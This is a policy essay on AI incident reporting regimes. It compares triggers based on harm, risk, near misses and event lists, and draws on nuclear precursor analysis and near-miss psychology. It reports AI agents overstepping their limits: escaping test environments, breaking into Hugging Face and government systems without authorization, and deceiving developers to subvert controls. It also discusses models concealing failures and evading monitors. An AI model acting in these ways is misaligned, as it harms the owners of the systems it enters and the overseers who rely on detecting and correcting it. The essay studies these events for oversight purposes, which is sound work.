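### Evidence of visible failures without listed harm

Failures of this kind were happening before 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares list models that cheated on coding problems and models that tried, in laboratory settings, to escape the servers hosting them. Many people dismissed these as products of artificial tests.

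The events of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they involved outside systems. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified from its models. The breach was visible, yet California officials said it did not meet the state's harm-based threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

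IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a ledger from Manifold Security, an AI security company, of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. "Harmful" here covers everything from escapes out of test environments to compromised software supply chains, so the count doesn't show how many incidents would have met a legal definition of harm. The ledger does show that agents fail in ways that outsiders can eventually document.

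Some warnings are visible only to someone who looks for them. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The evidence was presumably already in company records. A reporting duty that starts when a company discovers a failure would have produced no reports until the company searched.

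The record is also biased toward failures that somebody noticed. Even 590 entries would not show how many models had successfully concealed what they did. The incidents make it plausible that today's agents often fail visibly before they cause a listed harm, but they are weak evidence about a future model that is much better at hiding its actions. If concealment improves, a pre-harm reporting duty will produce the most information in its early years, which is a reason not to postpone it.

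### Whether people would recognize a warning

The best-known text on recognizing warnings is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Yudkowsky asks whether any sign will convince people that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is near, which is a slightly different question from how they would respond to accidents. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 percent of the time.

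Yudkowsky's explanation is that people feared looking foolish more than they doubted the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that AI will produce signs of danger but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because each sign "is always going to be arguable".

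His argument also applies fairly well to accidents. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Soares's post, expected people to explain away an AI disaster by blaming, for example, one company's wicked chief executive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, and AI companies responding that the solution is to let them build a better AI for pandemic defense. In both cases, people notice the disaster but draw a lesson that doesn't change AI development.

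People can also get used to warnings. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* applies an idea from accident research called the "normalization of deviance", in which a fault causes no immediate disaster and people who have reasons to ignore it learn that they can. Investigators find the warnings afterwards, when their meaning is obvious. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) calls a similar process "frog boiling" and describes it as a real risk with cyberattacks, which have been gradually getting worse.

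The same essay shows that public alarm can bear little relation to an attack's technical severity. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid did real damage but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's control systems, yet it led to queues for gasoline, panic buying and White House involvement.

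A reporting trigger could serve part of the purpose of a fire alarm. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people obey alarms largely because they have practiced since childhood, and suggested choosing a somewhat arbitrary event in advance and training people to respond to it. A statute can do this for a company's staff. An engineer who finds that an AI agent has entered another firm's network would only have to persuade her managers that the event fits the statute's definition, not that it is frightening.

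That works only if the definition leaves little to argue about. California's deception provision requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the engineer and her managers could have much the same argument as the students in the smoky room.

A report also has to meet fewer conditions than a warning shot. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for an event that would move society to restrain AI. The event must be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden, unexpected and attributed to AI, it must turn people against further AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready. An official can act on a report without being shocked or surprised, as long as she receives it in time, knows that an AI was responsible, and has something she can do. Attribution is often easier before harm occurs. The essay notes how hard it would be to prove that an AI helped to make a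 virus that was already spreading, whereas a developer that catches its own agent in another company's network can check its own records.

But normalization is a danger for the authority as well. Most pre-harm reports will concern events after which nothing terrible happened, and an office that receives hundreds of them may start to treat the next one as routine.

### Whether anyone would act

Soares used the COVID pandemic to test the hope that governments would act on a warning. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. His main example was a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, though he allowed that experts might name better targets. Few researchers wanted to do this work and little money depended on it, while the pandemic had killed millions of people. By October 2022 he judged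 that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that if governments could not coordinate on this easy case after such a warning, they would not do so for AI, where enormous economic interests work against coordination.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that COVID is only one example, and that governments can fail at an easy task yet manage a harder one. Other commenters cited nuclear non-proliferation and the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals as successes. Kaj Sotala recalled research suggesting that governments can easily ban things that nobody wants very much, which is little reassurance about AI because many people want it. Another reply was that governments never regarded COVID as a warning about laboratories, because the official view was that the virus came from animals. If so, governments failed to recognize the warning, and COVID is weaker evidence of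 whether officials act on warnings they accept.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that Soares was focusing on the wrong people, because they hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behave, whether or not it moved governments. Larsen agreed. He thought a warning unlikely but valuable if it came, with about an 80 percent chance of shifting resources toward safety and a 70 percent chance that the shift would be enough. Lifland thought a warning likely, at 75 percent, but rarely decisive. For a world otherwise headed for disaster, he separately estimated a 50 percent chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would change the outcome. Multiplying his four estimates gives about a 0.66 percent chance that a warning would come and lead to a plan that changed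 the outcome.

All of them had drastic measures or the survival of humanity in mind. A duty to report incidents is a much smaller demand on a government than a worldwide research ban, so Soares's example is weak evidence that legislatures would refuse to impose a reporting duty.

### What followed the summer of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a more direct test. By 23 July, members of the House of Representatives had a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, and to extend it to models still in training. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

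On 4 September, the three state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, wrote that the agents' behavior "should serve as a warning shot to us all". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that they asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. Five days later OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, and backed four California bills, some of which it had earlier declined to endorse. OpenAI attributed its change of mind on those bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), so the incidents may not be the whole explanation. The Associated Press reported later that month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest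 models.

Washington was slower to adopt binding rules. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public information about incidents. Several senators agreed, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Its chairman, Josh Hawley, preferred to make companies pay for what their agents do. *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* (MeriTalk, 2026) quotes his principle as "You are responsible for the damage you cause." The bill that he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the next day had not passed by early November. Liability may make developers more careful, but if it applies only when there is damage, authorities could still receive no report of a harmless failure.

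In October, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defense official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Federal agencies published voluntary incident practices the next day, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Australia went further after an OpenAI agent entered part of a government health portal without permission. Its government announced plans for a law that would require AI companies to report such incidents, according to the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both told Australia's parliament that they supported a reporting duty.

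AI also became an election issue. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what the new Democratic majorities in Congress would do. As of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

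This record fits Hubinger and Shah's expectation better than Soares's, at least in the short run. A company changed its position within weeks and interrupted its own work, and Congress produced bills and hearings. The change may have been self-interested. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Hawley accused AI executives of wanting to help write their own rules. Whatever their motives, developers' support removes one obstacle to a reporting law.

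The reactions also followed publicity. Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion, and journalists and outside researchers uncovered other incidents. Nobody knows whether a confidential report to a state emergency office would have had a comparable effect. A reporting duty could have changed the timing, though. In Manifold's ledger, the median delay between an incident's first action and its disclosure was 70 days, and OpenAI officials had known for weeks that agents had hijacked a German website before the public heard of it.

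### The case that the alarm was overdone

A skeptic can look at the same incidents and find little damage in most of them. Anthropic's model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, but none went through, and the department said its systems were never compromised. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent opened patients' medical files in Australia. The agents at Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards and pursuing what OpenAI called a rather narrow testing goal. These incidents make the news as plane crashes do, while nobody reports the enormous number of agents that finished their work without trouble.

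Not knowing how many tasks agents carried out is a serious problem, because fifty-nine incidents in 15 months could be a high rate or a tiny one. A reporting duty limited to failures won't provide the total number of tasks. The skeptic is also right that a senator calling a small event a near-catastrophe doesn't make it one.

However, we would expect low damage from a failure that people catch before it does serious harm. The skeptic's argument matters for how strongly governments should react to each report, but much less for whether they should receive it. Someone outside the company has to know what the agent did, which system it entered and what stopped it to judge that an incident was minor. Manifold found that companies had fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 percent of its cases.

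## What precursor events reveal about later disasters

An authority that receives reports of harmless failures has to work out what they imply about harmful ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a program for this since 1979, set up after an accident that closely resembled an earlier, harmless event at another plant.

### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a safety system at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio gave a false signal, and one of the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor lost its water supply. As a result, pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. It opened and closed nine times, then stuck open, letting coolant escape. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the operator shut the reactor down by hand, and within six minutes the cooling water had reached its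 boiling point. About 25 minutes later, the operator realized the relief valve was stuck and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor core was undamaged.

Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania failed. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. This time, according to the NRC, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. Part of the core melted. Mike Derivan had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977. The editor's introduction to his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* says the two events started almost exactly alike.

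A disaster like this needs a first failure and then further failures that turn it into damage. The risk per year is therefore the number of first failures per year multiplied by the chance that the rest follow. A harmless event is evidence of how often first failures happen. The Davis-Besse reactor was only half a year old when its valve stuck, which suggests that such failures were not very rare. The event also exposed a gap in expert knowledge, because the NRC's 1975 study of reactor risk had not considered the type of control system that gave the false signal.

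The plant reported the event in a document dated 7 October 1977, 13 days afterward. The authority therefore had an early report, but the accident still happened. The corrective actions in the NRC's record all concern Davis-Besse: staff installed a missing relay in the valve's control circuit, watched for false signals and planned new alarms. A duty to report before harm would have accomplished little more here, because nobody had the job of asking where else the same thing could happen.

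In 1978 an expert committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyze precursors as they appeared. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an inquiry concluded that the industry and the NRC must evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979 and released the program's first major report in June 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

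Three Mile Island also shows that a harm threshold can exclude even a partial nuclear meltdown. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) classifies the accident itself as a near miss, with no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million. Even if that entire cost had been property damage, it would fall just short of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### How the NRC scores a precursor

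The program estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. For an event that starts a possible accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the "conditional core damage probability", which is the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. NRC (1999) describes the method as mapping the observed failures onto accident sequences in a risk model of the plant.

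Suppose, with invented figures, that damage to the core requires three failures: a relief valve sticks open (1 chance in 100 when it is needed), the operators fail to close the backup valve (1 in 20), and the emergency cooling fails (1 in 50). If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the relief valve sticks open, but the operators close the backup valve and no damage follows. The analyst replaces the 1 in 100 with certainty and keeps the other two figures, which gives 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 20 stays even though the operators succeeded, because the next crew might not.

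Analysts use a different measure when equipment is broken or missing but no accident sequence has begun. They multiply the increase in the annual risk of core damage by how long the fault lasted. If a broken pump raised the risk from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000 a year, and nobody fixed it for three months, the added probability is 4 in 100,000 times a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000.

Under both measures, an event is a precursor at 1 in a million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" precursor at 1 in 1,000, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The one exception is that an event that starts a possible accident may have to meet a higher threshold to count as a precursor, which excludes routine reactor shutdowns. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

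The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists every significant precursor found so far. These are five of them:

| Event | What happened | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, March 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled emergency cooling | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Faulty instruments hid a shortage of water in a steam generator | 30% |
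| Davis-Besse, December 1977 | A test found both emergency feedwater pumps inoperable | 3% |
| Three Mile Island, April 1978 | Steam relief valves took about four minutes to close after a shutdown | 0.6% |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse barely counts as significant. The December test scored 30 times higher, even though no accident sequence began during it. In the terms used for AI incidents, that test found a hazard, so a reporting trigger that covered near misses but not hazards would have missed the more serious of the two events.

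The list has 57 entries, and 36 of them date from before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the reactor's core. The estimated probabilities of core damage for those 36 events add up to about 0.96. If the estimates were right and the events independent, the industry should have expected roughly one case of core damage among them, and the chance of at least one was about two in three. None of the 36 damaged a core. The sum is rough, because two events account for almost three-quarters of it and the NRC acknowledges that the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated some risks. But it suggests that evidence of a serious accident risk existed before Three Mile Island, in separate reports that nobody had added up.

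Combining reports can also reveal dangers that no single report shows. In an example from the NRC, a backup generator fails a monthly test, and engineers conclude that it could not have worked since the previous test. The plant's other generator had been out of service for five days of that month for planned maintenance, so the plant had no working backup generator for those five days. Analysts search up to a year of a plant's other reports for such overlaps, but they still miss some because plants don't usually have to report the failure of one backup when another remains.

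The program's reviewers also took time to learn which events mattered. In the 1970s and 1980s they usually excluded failures that left a backup in place, but later experience showed that some of these were serious enough to be precursors. Today they screen about 100 to 200 reports a year and rule out around 85 percent of them using a list of recognizable events and faults, so only the rest need detailed analysis.

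### The chance that a disaster comes before any report

The previous sections' severity calculation asked how often the first harm would be a catastrophe. A similar calculation covers failures that either do no harm or end in disaster. Let *p* be the chance that an event becomes a disaster and *d* the chance that a harmless event leads to a report. Out of many events, a share *p* are disasters and a share (1 − *p*)*d* are harmless events that someone reports. The authority never hears of the others. So the chance that the first event it hears of is a disaster is

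*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

| Chance that an event becomes a disaster (*p*) | *d* = 50% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on how *p* compares with *d*. If the two are equal, a report and a disaster are about equally likely to come first. If *p* is 1 percent and *d* is 10 percent, the authority can expect about 10 reports before the disaster, but only about one if *d* is also 1 percent.

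Reporting rates can easily be this low because each report depends on several steps. If a company notices half of its harmless failures, the law's definition covers 40 percent of those, and the company reports half of the ones it should, *d* is 10 percent. If the law requires reports only after harm occurs, the second figure falls to zero and only voluntary reports remain. Noticing failures is also difficult. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

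A long run without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance *p* that an event becomes a disaster were 3 percent, 100 events in a row would still pass harmlessly about 5 percent of the time. By the statistical "rule of three", *n* events without a disaster show with 95 percent confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Even if the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger of rogue agents were all comparable, which they aren't, they would by this rule be consistent with a 5 percent chance of disaster per incident.

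An authority relying on counting alone would need about 3,000 harmless events to establish that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to establish that it is below the NRC's threshold of 1 in a million. The NRC can estimate such small probabilities because it multiplies the probabilities of separate steps, each of which happens often enough for engineers to measure.

### When one event predicts the next

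The formula and the rule of three assume that every event has the same *p* and *d* and that outcomes are independent. These assumptions are roughly true for valves of one design in similar plants, but AI systems could violate them in several ways.

Copies of a model share the same weights. If 100 copies do similar work without causing a disaster, that may be closer to one test repeated 100 times than to 100 independent tests. A flaw that appears only in unusual conditions would have gone undetected, and many copies might fail together once those conditions arose.

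Developers also replace their models often, and one model's record does not establish an upper limit on *p* for its successor. Suppose *p* starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with each generation, reaching 1.6 percent by the fifth. An authority that pooled all its data would then underestimate the current risk, particularly if most of the events came from the early models.

A developer's response to a report also changes these numbers. Removing the cause lowers *p*, but training away only the visible misbehavior lowers *d* and leaves *p* unchanged.

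### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

The idea that small accidents predict large ones dates back at least to the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich, working from insurance records, proposed that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* (2023) describes a later version with 600 unsafe acts at the base, then 30 near misses, 10 minor injuries and one major injury. The two versions give quite different ratios, which is a reason not to treat either as a fixed law.

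*Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* (2018) used Heinrich's triangle to infer accidents that nobody had observed. It found one explosion in the Chinese sand-casting industry since 2001 and concluded that 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 no-injury accidents had also occurred. The same reasoning applied to AI would let someone deduce hundreds of unreported near misses from a single disaster, or predict a disaster once the near misses reached 300.

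The weaker claim that serious and minor accidents have similar risk factors matters more for reporting. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* (2024) states it as an assumption. If so, removing the causes of minor accidents would prevent major ones, whatever the ratio. Critics dispute this as well. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* (2019) mentions researchers who blame accidents mainly on poor management systems rather than the human acts that Heinrich emphasized, although many industries still use the triangle.

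Minor accidents reveal little about major ones when the two have different causes, as with chatbots giving bad medical advice and the theft of a model's weights. A power plant that stops its workers from slipping on the stairs will have fewer injuries, but its relief valves will be just as likely to fail.

The reporting formula can hide this problem. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 AI failures are careless mistakes that never lead to disaster, and companies report 11 percent of them. The other 100 are failures that a model conceals. One in ten of these becomes a disaster, and companies report only 1 percent of the rest. Overall, *p* is 1 percent and *d* is about 10 percent, so the chance that a disaster comes before any report is about 9 percent. But the chance that a disaster comes before any report *of a concealed failure* is 92 percent. The authority would receive about 100 reports, and 99 of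 them would be about careless mistakes.

The NRC's method avoids the worst of this problem because it counts a mishap, such as a worker's fall, only if it disables something that protects the core. Precursor analysis therefore depends only on the narrower claim that a particular failure could lead to a particular disaster, which engineers can check against the plant's design. The argument for reporting near misses should rest on the same claim rather than on the triangle.

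### Why near misses reassure people

A true precursor does little good if the people who see it conclude that all is well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, where only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different.

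In a follow-up experiment, every participant received the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. The paragraph made people more willing to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, giving a manager the correct probability may not be enough to change the decision.

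A failure that ends harmlessly is slightly reassuring. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that 1 percent or 20 percent of stuck valves lead to core damage, for an average of 10.5 percent. If a valve then sticks without causing core damage, Bayes' rule lowers that average to about 9.5 percent. But she should also raise her estimate of how often valves stick. For a rare failure, the second revision could easily outweigh the first and leave her more worried than before.

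Other professionals show the same tendency. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read fictional accounts of colleagues who took off into questionable weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The participants treated close calls much like safe flights. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

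Near misses do not always encourage people to take risks. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin used scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and found that people take more risks when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), a harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves, but a near miss that came with vivid bad news did not. Tinsley and colleagues also excluded last-minute rescues and studied only near misses that ended well by chance. The engineer who catches an AI agent raising the chlorine level might be alarmed, because she knows how close it came to disaster and that she stopped it.

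These were mostly decisions about invented scenarios, so they don't show how often a company would misjudge a real incident. But they point to a weakness in any reporting trigger that relies on staff to judge whether an event increased the risk of catastrophe, because those staff will have just watched it end harmlessly. The NRC's scoring partly corrects for this because a lucky outcome doesn't lower the score, and any score above 1 in 1,000 is reported to Congress regardless of how concerned people are.

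### What AI lacks

Nobody has a tested model of how AI failures unfold that could be used to calculate the chance that a near miss leads to disaster. At the water plant, a disaster could unfold in five steps: the agent exceeds its task, finds the password, and raises the chlorine setting, the engineer misses the change, and the water reaches people's homes. An engineer could estimate the probability of the last two steps from records of alarms and staff errors. The first three depend on how a particular model behaves in a situation its developer may never have tested, and their probabilities could change with the next version. Without those probabilities, an official can say that the near miss was a step toward harm but not whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

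Ortega proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This would be a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person did so with the system's help, the company would have to report it, even if the intrusion did no damage. The case could do part of what a risk model does. It would show which part of the safety argument had failed, much as a risk model shows which barrier has failed, but it would not give a probability. An event that nobody had foreseen also might not contradict any claim in the case.

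Deliberate attacks are harder to predict from precursors than equipment failures are. An attacker looks for the weakest barrier and changes plans when it is repaired, so past failure rates are a poor guide to what he will do next. The NRC doesn't attempt this calculation even for reactors, and its precursor program leaves out security-related reports. The same exclusion for AI would leave out stolen weights and help with weapons. A model that deliberately evades its monitors would also adapt as an attacker does. Precursor analysis is therefore most promising for careless accidents, and reports of thefts or concealment need a different justification, such as giving officials time to warn the likely targets.

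AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses either, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The lack of reports is part of the reason it has no risk model for scoring events. The NRC uses plant reports to correct its risk models as well as to score events. After decades of this, most of its plant models still leave out internal fires, floods or both. It started with rough calculations and reports that plants had filed years earlier, including the one from Davis-Besse. An AI authority could likewise collect reports before it knows how to score them, and score them later.

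## Writing a trigger that does not rest on speculation

The NRC can estimate how close an event came to disaster because it has risk models of the plants and time to run them. An AI company has no such model during an incident, and the law may give it only 72 hours to report. Its staff need a trigger they can recognize without estimating a probability. Critics doubt that anyone can write such a trigger for events that hurt nobody.

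### The objection to reporting what might have happened

A duty to report harm depends on whether somebody was hurt, which can be checked. If companies must report what might have happened, they have to guess what would have happened if, say, an engineer had looked away or a filter had failed, and no record can confirm the guess. Honest companies would guess differently. If one puts the chance that an event could have killed people at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, perhaps only the first will report. An official comparing the two would then think the first company was more dangerous, when it was actually more careful.

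A vaguely worded trigger gives officials a lot of discretion. After a disaster, almost any earlier oddity looks like a warning, and a prosecutor could claim that the company should have reported it. A company that fears this may report everything, which makes the serious events harder to spot, or it may ask its lawyers to find reasons why nothing qualified.

Opponents of the American bills have also objected more broadly to the evidence behind them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed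 SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless amended.

Harm-based triggers also rest partly on speculation. To say that a death resulted from a theft of model weights, a company must judge whether the person would have lived without the theft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) ran ten AI incidents through a procedure for deciding which ones need an international response. In cases of psychological harm involving chatbots, it found that nobody could tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

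Newsom's complaint can also support early reporting, because reports can provide some of the evidence he wanted, and a duty that applies only after harm would produce that evidence later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by generating evidence.

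Neither reply helps if the trigger is badly worded, and most of the objection is about wording. Drafters have tried three kinds of trigger. A *risk test* requires a report when an event shows that the danger of catastrophe has grown. A *near-miss test* requires one when an event could have caused serious harm. An *event list* names specific events, such as a theft of model weights, and requires a report whenever one occurs.

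### The risk test

SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both combined a list of events with a risk test. The events included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. SB 1047 required a report only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the bill's term for harm on a mass scale. The RAISE Act required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk. New York later replaced this wording with California's four triggers, so all three state laws now apply a risk test only to deception.

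California's deception provision did not originally have one. These are the changes between the July 2025 text and the final text, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded them in its July and September analyses:

| Event | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Reportable at once | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
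| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | Reportable at once | Reportable if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

But the legislature also lowered the casualty threshold for "catastrophic risk" from more than 100 people to more than 50.

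The change to the deception provision made the trigger more speculative. The July version required a developer to establish what its model had done. The final text also requires it to establish how much the danger of a catastrophe has increased, which is the kind of guess that critics of early triggers object to.

The phrase "materially increased" is hard to apply even for someone who knows the probabilities. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one of its models at 1 in 100,000 and, after an incident, revises this to 1 in 10,000. The risk is ten times higher but has risen by only 0.009 percentage points, and the statute doesn't specify whether the relative or the absolute increase determines materiality.

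The baseline for measuring an increase in risk is also unclear. A theft of weights makes the world more dangerous. But an agent that deceives its developer may have had the same tendency since training, so the incident reveals a danger without adding to it, and the company could argue that the risk had not increased. A legislature that wants a risk test should at least cover events showing that a risk is higher *than the developer had previously assessed*.

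The risk test concerns what lawmakers care about, so it excludes trivial events and, if no list restricts it, can cover dangers that nobody foresaw. But companies can easily avoid it, particularly when the law adds it to other conditions. California's deception provision has four conditions in all. Suppose a company's lawyers can find a respectable argument against each condition in three cases out of ten. If those arguments are independent, only 24 percent of events will meet all four conditions beyond dispute.

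### The near-miss test

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that compulsory reporting cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company. The two recommendations belong together, because a law that covered near misses only after a model's release would leave out agents that escape from tests.

A legal near-miss test needs more precise wording than a research definition. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, and they offer this only as a working definition. As a legal trigger, it would cover nearly every malfunction, since almost any malfunction could have hurt someone if enough else had gone wrong. Adding the word "serious" would set a minimum severity for the harm but would not limit how many further mishaps the company has to imagine.

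The OECD similarly defines a "serious AI hazard" as an event that "could plausibly lead to" deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or other listed harms. Ortega approves of covering events before harm occurs but objects that this wording gives a company no "clear algorithm" its staff can follow to decide whether an event qualifies. In his example, a company realizes that someone will use its system to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If no expert on water infrastructure is on call, the response team may not know whether the attack could plausibly threaten national security.

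A reporting trigger can include the words "could have" without resting on speculation, and nuclear regulation already uses one successfully. Under the NRC's rules, as Ortega describes them, a plant must report an event that could have caused a fault in the backup system that removes leftover heat from the reactor, even if the system kept working and nobody needed it. The plant's engineers can apply this test by working out whether one named system they know well could have failed, without having to work out whether people could have died.

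An AI law could borrow this approach by requiring a report of any event that could have disabled a developer's ability to monitor a model or shut it down. The developer's engineers can tell whether an event qualifies by examining their own equipment, without knowing anything about water plants or pathogens.

Another way to limit the test is to count safeguards. A company would have to report when only one remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented an agent's action from causing a listed harm. The incident at the water plant would qualify because the engineer was the last safeguard. This test is clearer than asking what could have happened, but a company might avoid reporting by claiming that another safeguard, such as a weekly inspection, would have caught the problem in time. The law would have to count only safeguards that the company has tested against that kind of failure.

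### The event list

Other dangerous industries rely heavily on lists of reportable events. Ortega gives several American examples. Airlines must report an in-flight fire. Laboratories must report when an organism escapes containment, as in a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill. In 2024 a nuclear operator had to notify the NRC because a backup containment structure had been out of operation for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. A technician can recognize each of these events without estimating the chance of a disaster.

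The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would require AI developers across the United States to report a list of events. They would have to report three of these within 72 hours even if no harm occurred: unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception. The bill would restore most of what California removed in 2025 and go further on loss of control. It would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois.

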